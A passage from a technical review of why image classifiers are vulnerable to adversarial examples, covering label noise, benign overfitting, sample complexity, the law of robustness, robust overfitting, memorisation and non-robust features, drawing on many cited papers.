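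The difficulty is that $N$ grows exponentially with the number of pixels if the region is the whole space of possible images. For MNIST and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require more than $10^{784}$ training images. A smaller region would need fewer images. For example, if a small share of the data were packed tightly into one place, a few mislabelled examples would make some of that data vulnerable.

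Real images occupy a small part of the space, but this does not seem enough to explain the experiments. In earlier results for a CIFAR-10 network, an attack with a budget of 0.001 needed about 70% label noise to reach an error of 80%. With a budget of 0.004, it needed only about 10%. If the data lay on a surface with $k$ dimensions, the theorem would predict that a budget four times as large reduces the noise needed by a factor of $4^k$. The observed factor is about 7, which makes $k$ about 1.4. Paleka and Sanyal consider a surface with fewer than two dimensions unrealistic for CIFAR-10.

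A sharper proof can't close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal construct a case in which the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Even when the number of training examples grows exponentially with the dimension, some classifier fits every label, right or wrong, and is vulnerable on almost no inputs. Random points on such a sphere are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong answer to a single point with almost no other inputs nearby.

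Trained networks apparently don't confine their wrong answers like this. Paleka and Sanyal trained a small network on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. The points hardly varied in the third dimension, so they lay close to a flat plane. Moving a point by 0.04 within that plane could fool the network only near the mislabelled points. But the network gave nearly every point one label at 0.04 above the plane and the other label at 0.04 below it, so a small step off the plane could change the answer almost anywhere. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, where fitting one noisy image made all the others easier to attack. This effect would also explain why label noise does so much damage in datasets far smaller than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that a guarantee holds at realistic sample sizes for networks with one hidden layer, but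 have not proved it.

### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

Most of these experiments flip labels uniformly at random, which is close to the most harmful choice. Paleka and Sanyal compared random flips with those of a saboteur who chooses where to put the mislabelled examples. If the attacker's budget doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor, random flips guarantee at least half as much adversarial error as the saboteur could.

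People's labelling mistakes differ from random noise. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) in which three people labelled each picture and the majority decided the label. About 9% of the resulting CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, as were about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels. The researchers trained some ResNet-34 networks until they fitted all of these labels, and trained others on the original labels or on labels with the same rate of random errors.

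On both datasets, random label noise reduced robustness to ℓ∞ PGD attacks more than human labelling mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

A probable reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual pictures. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than the average for their classes. A wrong label on an unusual picture endangers fewer inputs than one on a typical picture, because fewer inputs resemble it. Paleka and Sanyal proved this for a simple distribution in which half the data falls into a few large groups and half into very many small ones. With random label noise, every model that fits all the training labels is vulnerable on a substantial share of inputs. If the same number of mistakes falls only on the small groups, some of these models are vulnerable on almost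 none.

Random label noise made networks much easier to attack in the MNIST experiments, but this result suggests that the same rate of human labelling mistakes may have little effect.

### Fitting noise in regression

Noise can also make a model vulnerable far from any training example. This is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the noise is random error in the training targets. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear models with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and Hao and Zhang considered the set with the smallest ℓ2 length.

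This kind of overfitting is benign when the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and a little in very many others. The model fits the random errors using weights in the many minor directions. As a simplified example, suppose that each of 100 training inputs has a component of length 0.1 in a direction of its own, and that each target is off by 1. A weight of 10 in each of these directions fits all the errors. A new input has almost no component in any of them, so these weights barely change its prediction. But the 100 weights have a combined length of $10 \times \sqrt{100} = 100$, so an attacker who moves an input by 0.01 in their combined direction changes the prediction by 1.

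Hao and Zhang's proof follows the same logic. Write $R_{\text{std}}$ for the model's average squared error on new inputs, measured against the true function, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ for the same error under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of $\alpha$. If $\hat\theta$ is the vector of learned weights, then

$$R_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; \alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|_2^2 + R_{\text{std}} .$$

In the benign setting, $R_{\text{std}}$ shrinks to zero as the training set grows. But unless the noise is very small, the length of the learned weights grows without limit, and so does $R_{\text{adv}}$ for any fixed budget, even though the true function is robust.

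If the targets contain no noise, the learned weights can't be longer than the true ones, and the model remains robust. In this setting, then, the vulnerability comes from fitting noise, not from interpolation itself. However, a later paper by Hou, Peng and Yang cites work by Donhauser and colleagues in which high-dimensional regression models that interpolated noiseless data were still vulnerable.

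Ridge regression, which adds the same penalty as L2 weight decay, does not always solve the problem. Hao and Zhang showed that when the inputs' variation and the true weights are spread over enough directions, a penalty strong enough to keep $R_{\text{adv}}$ bounded increases $R_{\text{std}}$, relative to using no penalty, by a factor that grows without limit. If only a few directions matter, a model that uses only those can be both accurate and robust, but the right number to keep is usually unknown.

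Hao and Zhang extended their result to wide two-layer networks using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This function describes how training on one input changes a network's output on another, and it stays almost constant when the network is very wide. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) object in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that the extension's assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model. They analyse deeper networks that learn smooth functions from noisy data.

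Their result depends on when training stops. With the right stopping time, the network's error under attack shrinks as fast as any method could make it shrink. If training continues until the network fits the noise, its error under attack is at least

$$D \,\ln(n r^d),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions, $r$ the ℓ2 budget and $D$ a positive constant. The quantity $n r^d$ is roughly proportional to the number of training examples within an attacker's reach. The theorem requires it to grow without limit, so more data makes the overfitted model worse. Intuitively, the attacker can pick the training example with the largest random error, and the more examples there are in reach, the larger that error is likely to be. The bound also holds for a specially designed kernel whose error without an attack does go to zero, so benign overfitting does not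 prevent the damage.

Hou and colleagues illustrated this by training a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. Partway through training, the network had learned a smooth curve, but by the end the curve had sharp spikes at the noisy points. They also calculated how idealised NTK networks would train on two synthetic datasets and on diabetes data. In all three cases, error under attack first fell and then rose. It rose drastically on the one-dimensional data and levelled off above its minimum on the other two.

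These theorems are hard to apply to images because they describe infinitely wide networks with a fixed number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, $n r^d$ is around $10^{-920}$, which has a negative logarithm, so the bound gives no information. Hou and colleagues leave open what happens when the dimension grows along with the dataset.

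### How much of the vulnerability comes from wrong labels?

Sanyal and colleagues write that classifiers in practice are much more vulnerable than memorised noise would make them, and that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a model robust. They give an example without noise, in which the inputs lie in discs arranged in a staircase and the two classes alternate from step to step. A straight diagonal line separates the classes perfectly but passes within about 0.008 of some discs. A staircase-shaped boundary also separates them and stays at least 0.146 from every disc. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce simple boundaries like the diagonal.

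The way a model represents its inputs also affects whether it can memorise wrong labels. In another of their constructions, the inputs are numbers close to integers, and the true label depends on certain binary digits of the nearest integer. A model limited to rules of this kind can't fit the wrong labels, and the rule that fits the training data best is accurate and robust. A model that divides the number line into intervals can fit every wrong label and still classify all new inputs correctly, but its adversarial error is at least 10%.

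They tested how representation affects robustness on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to broader groups. One ResNet-50 was trained on the 100 detailed classes, and its outputs were added up by group. It had a lower error at every attack strength than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the groups. Both networks were trained on the same pictures, so the detailed labels had apparently led the first to learn more robust features.

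Wrong labels also don't explain targeted attacks well. An attacker can alter one photograph of a banana so that a model gives it any of several unrelated labels. If mislabelled neighbours alone caused this, the training set would need a banana-like picture with each of those labels, all very close to the original photograph. Label noise could still contribute indirectly by making the network's boundaries less stable overall.

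Wrong labels are not necessary for adversarial examples either, since the squiggle network was easy to attack without ever having seen one.

The best available estimate for photographs comes from Paleka and Sanyal's CIFAR-10 networks. Memorising human mistakes in about 9% of the labels made a network only slightly easier to attack than training on the original labels did. Random noise at the same rate made it clearly easier to attack, which suggests that the mistakes already in the original labels had not done most of the possible damage. Ordinary labelling mistakes therefore probably account for only a small part of a CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability, while random or deliberately planted label noise can add a great deal to it.

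## Do more data, larger models or robust training remove the problem?

A training set large enough for high clean accuracy may be much too small for high robust accuracy, even if every label is correct. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a very simple kind of data.

In their example, each class forms a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on a vector $\theta$ for label +1 and on $-\theta$ for label −1. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Each entry of an input also contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions, the noise in each entry can therefore be much larger than the signal.

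One labelled example $(x, y)$ is still enough for ordinary learning. The learner sets $w = yx$ and classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$. Each entry of $w$ is mostly noise, but the signal adds up across the entries to about $d$. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a random error of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is smaller than $d$ for the permitted $\sigma$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier usually misclassifies at most 1% of inputs.

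An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling out. As with any linear classifier, an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker lower the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which here is roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$. The attack succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $1/\sigma$. If the learner averages $n$ examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and the damage to roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt{n}$. This is less than the signal when

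$$n \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\approx\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

For a fixed budget, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 55 for pictures with 3,072 values and about 390 for 224 by 224 pixel colour pictures.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learner, however clever, will misclassify about half the inputs under attack. A limited sample leaves the learner uncertain about $\theta$. Let $z$ be the best estimate of $\theta$ from that sample. If no entry of $z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, an attacker can subtract $z$ from every input in the +1 class and add it to every input in the −1 class. A learner with only that sample then cannot tell the two classes apart. The same two perturbations work against any model trained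 on those examples, so adversarial examples can transfer between models even when the models have no design fault.

This is overfitting only in a loose sense. The weights are mostly noise from the sample, but every label is correct, the classifier is linear, and the noise does almost no harm except under attack. The classifier resembles the regression models of Hao and Zhang, whose many small errors also cancelled out on ordinary inputs.

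Not every kind of data requires the extra training examples. In a second case, each input value is exactly +1 or −1. A non-linear classifier can round every value back to the nearer of the two, which undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one training example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and with an added rounding layer, a network needed far fewer training digits for robust accuracy. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

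Schmidt and colleagues also found the gap in real pictures. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but its robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on test images, at 47%, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%. They then trained networks on parts of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

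But more data does not make every training method robust. The averaging classifier becomes robust as its sample grows, whereas Kindermans and Staats's network was still easy to attack after ordinary training on about 66 million squiggles. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, the networks with the best robust accuracy had almost always been trained against the strongest attacks. Extra data probably helps most when training already includes attacks.

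### Larger collections and generated images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways, including colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and blur and similar corruptions. For each model they measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that it misclassified after the change. Their fitted trend was

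$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

Each tenfold increase in data therefore lowered the success rate by about 3.2 percentage points. According to the formula, the rate falls from about 36% with the smallest training set to about 23% with the largest.

Much of that fall may come from model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and model size together, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters (adjustable weights) lowered it by 12.5 points. The choice of images also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

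These attacks did not use gradients and had no limit on the size of the change. They also did not search for the worst perturbation of each image, so the study mostly measures how models perform under alterations designed in advance. It gives little indication of how the models would perform against PGD.

Additional images have a clearer benefit in adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) labelled 500,000 extra images with an ordinary classifier, which was itself easy to attack, and added them to CIFAR-10. The best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

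The extra pictures can also come from an image generator. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with large numbers of generated images. Robust accuracy increased with the number of images and the size of the network, but the trend levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures no longer show their original class and fool people too. Low-quality generated images limited the gains from scale.

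Robust accuracy figures are comparable only if they come from the same attack. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 whose robust accuracy was 52.6% under ten steps of PGD but 47.7% under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The budget was 8/255 in both cases. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack by default.

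### The law of robustness

Robust fitting may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in a model's output per unit of ℓ2 distance in its input. A small $L$ protects the training examples because, if a model outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker must move a training example by at least $1/L$ to bring its output to zero.

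Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions so closely that it must have fitted some of the noise in their labels. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the law states that

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Keeping $L$ constant as the data grows therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, while fitting the labels takes only about $n$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The small Inception network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 1.65 million parameters. The law's lower limit on $L$ is almost ten times as high for a model of that size as for one with 154 million.

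The law holds because, for many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs. It therefore can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. If the labels are random, the chance that a given function fits all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the data only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

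The proof assumes that the inputs have this property, called isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have it. The labels must also contain some noise, because otherwise a small, smooth model might fit them perfectly. The model's parameters must not be extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke used squared error and ℓ2 distance, whereas most attacks on image classifiers use ℓ∞. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites later work that extends results of this type to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions for models with several outputs and for data that varies less regularly.

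The factor of $d$ depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and derives a lower limit on $L$ that grows like $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size. More data therefore makes smooth fitting harder in principle, but for CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so this limit has almost no practical effect. A second limit without isoperimetry, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, is also weak once a model has more parameters than training examples.

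The effective dimension of real pictures may be far smaller than their number of pixel values. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were a hundredth of its 3,072 pixel values, the estimate of 154 million parameters would fall to about 1.5 million. Bubeck and Sellke applied the same approach to MNIST in a comparison they call highly speculative. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 would imply one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were training robustly at the time had between 100 million and one billion.

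Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. A model could store all the training pictures and put a smooth bump of the right sign around each one. This takes about $nd$ parameters and fits any labels smoothly if the pictures are far apart. But most new pictures would fall outside every bump, so the model would have learned nothing that helps classify them. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model remained vulnerable however many parameters it had, while another became robust at about $nd$ parameters.

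The law applies only to models that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a smaller model could avoid the limit if training stops before the model fits the noise, and they cite experiments by Rice and colleagues as practical support.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network's test performance usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, long after the network has fitted its training set. On four datasets, Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training eventually made networks worse at resisting attacks on test images, even as they kept getting better at resisting attacks on training images. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

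| Dataset | Budget | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked the network on them throughout training, and kept the version that did best. That version, a ResNet-18, had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% they could have reached by using the test set to choose.

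Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on ordinary PGD training, but that figure came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment and trained to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and 20-step attack.

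Regularisation was less effective than early stopping. Weight decay, or an L2 penalty, had helped the small networks tested by Galloway, Tanay and Taylor. Here, when training ran to the end, a ResNet-18 reached 44.8% with the best L2 penalty and 47.0% with the best L1 penalty. Stronger penalties prevented overfitting only by stopping the network from learning enough. Altering the training images did not beat early stopping either.

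Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Rice and colleagues varied a network's width and found that wider networks generally had higher robust accuracy, both at their best point during training and at the end. At every width, robust accuracy was lower at the end than at its best point. Larger models and longer training both allow a closer fit to the training data, but only longer training reduced robust accuracy.

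Robust overfitting accounts for only part of the remaining vulnerability. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that finished with 84.8% clean accuracy and 44.9% robust accuracy under PGD, a gap of about 40 points. At its best point, it had 83.8% clean and 52.6% robust accuracy, so even ideal early stopping would still have left a gap of about 31 points.

### Memorising attacked pictures

Adversarially trained networks can memorise random labels. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a large network with TRADES. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both with and without an attack. Ordinary PGD training could not fit the same random labels, although it easily fitted the true ones.

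The difference lies in the order in which the two methods learn. TRADES has a separate loss for clean pictures, which dominates at first. During the first 25 passes through the data, the network began to memorise the clean pictures without becoming robust, and it learned to resist attacks only later. PGD training uses attacked pictures from the start. The attack changes abruptly whenever the weights change, so successive updates change the weights in inconsistent directions. When Dong and colleagues started PGD training with clean pictures and gradually placed more emphasis on attacked ones, the network also fitted the random labels. The robust networks of Sanyal and colleagues may therefore have left some wrong labels unfitted because of the training method, not a lack of capacity.

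Dong and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting happens because models memorise labels that are too certain. A standard training label gives one class a probability of 100% and every other class 0%. That is reasonable for a clear photograph of a cat, but some cat photographs lie close to the boundary between cats and dogs. The worst allowed change to such a photograph may make it ambiguous, yet adversarial training still teaches the model to classify it as a cat with complete confidence. The correct label for the original photograph then acts like a noisy label for the attacked version.

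Two observations support this. Robust overfitting did not occur when the attack budget was small, and a small budget should make fewer pictures ambiguous. Dong and colleagues also ranked the training pictures by difficulty, measured as loss under attack, for two networks trained from different random starts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the pictures themselves.

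They then discouraged the network from becoming too confident by adding a penalty that kept its predictions for each picture close to a running average of its earlier ones. With the penalty, robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 55.8% and ended at 54.8%, compared with 52.6% and 44.9% without it. Final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.8% to 49.6%. This fits their explanation, but the penalty could also work for other reasons, so the result doesn't prove that overconfident labels are the only cause.

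Adversarial training can fit rare images without making a network robust on similar new ones. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the training images have a memorisation score above 0.15. A ResNet-18 eventually classified nearly all of these images correctly and resisted attacks on about 80% of them. On test images that resembled them, its clean accuracy gradually rose to nearly 40%, but its robust accuracy stayed at around 10% throughout training.

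Feldman's long-tail argument therefore seems to hold for clean accuracy but not for robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues, citing Schmidt and colleagues, argue that a model needs many more examples of a rare kind of picture to resist an attack on it than to recognise it, and the training set may contain only one or two.

Memorising rare pictures also made the network worse on typical ones. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on typical pictures alone had 92% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test pictures. When Xu and colleagues added all the rare pictures to the training set, these figures fell to 85% and 44%. This is surprising because larger training sets usually help.

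Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the rare pictures look more like another class than like their own. For example, CIFAR-100 contains a picture of a plate that looks very much like an apple. A network that learns to label every similar picture a plate will have trouble with apples. In support of this, they found that adding rare pictures made the network's internal representations of different classes more alike. Ordinary training did not have this problem, perhaps because an ordinary network can memorise the plate using details that have little to do with its overall appearance.

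### Leaks about the training data

If a model responds differently to its training pictures than to new ones, an attacker may be able to tell which pictures it trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses the model's outputs for a picture to guess whether it was in the training set. If half the pictures were in that set, blind guessing is right 50% of the time. The attacker's advantage is twice the improvement over 50%, so being right 60% of the time gives an advantage of 20%.

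*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six defences against adversarial examples and found that all of them increased this advantage. At most, the advantage was 4.5 times that of an undefended model on a set of face photographs, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

These ratios do not measure how often an attacker would guess correctly, because an undefended model may leak very little information. But the direction of the effect fits the other evidence on memorisation. The ResNet-18 that Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had about 85% robust accuracy on its training pictures and only 22% on test pictures. An attacker can use such a gap to guess whether a picture was in the training set, by perturbing it and checking whether the model still classifies it correctly.

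### When overfitting does no harm in theory

Some theoretical models can fit their training data almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new data. Earlier work proved this for linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch contributes to the answer.

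In their model, one patch contains a signal $\mu$ that identifies the class, and the other patches contain only Gaussian noise. The simplified transformer has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Write $\sigma_p$ for the noise level and $\tau$ for the attacker's ℓ2 budget per patch. If the signal is strong enough, the training set large enough and $\tau$ moderate compared with the length of $\mu$, adversarial training brings the loss on attacked training pictures close to zero. The error rate on new pictures under attack is then at most

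$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_p^2}\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the limit on clean error. For example, if the clean limit is $e^{-12}$, or about 0.0006%, a budget of half the signal's length divides the exponent by four, and the limit under attack becomes $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

The attacker's budget also affects how the transformer learns. With a small budget, attention learns to pick out the patch that contains the signal, much as in ordinary training. With a moderate budget, the attack cancels this learning, attention stays spread almost evenly over the patches, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still be robust, but only with a stronger signal or more training pictures. With a large budget, the error on new pictures becomes substantial.

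This does not contradict Hao and Zhang's result, because their regression models had fitted random errors in the training targets. In the transformer model, the noise is in the pictures and every label is correct, so the network has no wrong labels to memorise.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet agree with their theory, but real image datasets are far from meeting its formal conditions. The theory requires each patch to have far more dimensions than the square of the number of training pictures. For CIFAR-10, that square is 2.5 billion, while a whole picture has only 3,072 values. The theorem also assumes that all pictures of a class contain the same clear signal, which leaves out the rare and ambiguous pictures that Xu and Dong and their colleagues blame for poor robustness.

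## Do attacks exploit features that predict the label?

Overfitting and wrong labels explain some adversarial examples, but not those of the squiggle network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that attacks often work by changing patterns that really predict the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, whether or not people can see it. If photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that predicts "cat" as well as the ears do, nothing in ordinary training favours the ears. An attacker who can make only small changes to the image can't remove the ears, but may be able to replace the texture with one typical of dogs.

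### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. They scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho \qquad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

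A feature is robustly useful if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \qquad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature clearly agrees with the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can make it disagree on average.

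For a linear feature, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a simple formula. Let $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data. With an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{s}.$$

The subtracted term is large when the feature varies little across the data, because a small step then covers much of its range.

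For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, A and B, with independent Gaussian noise. An attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

| | Number A | Number B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for each label | ±3 | ±0.04 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 4 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation over all the data | 5 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.6 − 0.1/5 = 0.58 | 0.8 − 0.1/0.05 = −1.2 |
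| Accuracy of a classifier that uses it alone | 77% | 91% |
| Accuracy of that classifier under attack | 77% | 2% |

B is the better predictor, but it is not robust. The most accurate classifier uses both numbers and gets about 94% of inputs right. Under attack, its accuracy falls to about 8% because it relies heavily on B.

Goh looked for features like B in the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, and at first found none. Goh searched the data's singular vectors, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation among the pictures. The fine-grained patterns were less robust than the coarse ones, but also less useful. But many weak features can add up to a useful one. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.05, their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.5. Goh built a useful, non-robust feature for trucks and frogs this way.

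Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Suppose C is a number with a standard deviation of 0.05 that is unrelated to the label. When C is added to A and the sum is scaled to unit variance, the result has a usefulness of 0.42 and a robust usefulness of about −1. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although everything predictive in it comes from A, which is robust. Experiments are needed to show whether real attacks change features like B or only features like C.

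### Removing non-robust features from the training set

Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of the CIFAR-10 training set that contained only robust features:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The activity of its last hidden layer, $g(x)$, served as a list of the features that a robust network uses.
2. For each training picture $x$, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps to make $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ as small as possible, where $x_r$ is the adjusted picture.
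3. They gave $x_r$ the label of $x$.
4. They trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

The random starting picture is unrelated to the label of $x$, so any features left over from it should not help the new network. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary ResNet-50 in place of the robust one. They tested every network on the normal CIFAR-10 test set.

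| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Matched to the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Matched to the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures gave a network with some robustness. Ilyas and colleagues attacked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second type of attack, which lowered its accuracy at the smaller budget by at most two more percentage points. Changing only the pictures made a large difference, so ordinary training does not make every network equally vulnerable.

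The control's pictures mostly looked like the random starting pictures, so their labels seemed wrong to people. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of normal test pictures correctly.

Training on the robustified pictures gave much less robustness than adversarial training did. Part of the gap comes from the difference between robustified and normal pictures. At a budget of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 77% on its training pictures, 62% on new robustified pictures and 48% on normal test pictures.

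In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robustified dataset and used AutoAttack to test a model trained on it. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original result. In one example with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it was 12.4%. They conclude that robust features alone can't make a model reliably robust, and that part of the vulnerability comes from the model and how it is trained.

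### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues then built training sets in which a network could learn the correct classes only from the perturbations:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every frog became a "horse" and every cat a "deer".
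3. They ran 100 steps of targeted PGD to make the network classify the picture as the target. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is about two brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class, trained a new network on these pictures from scratch and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

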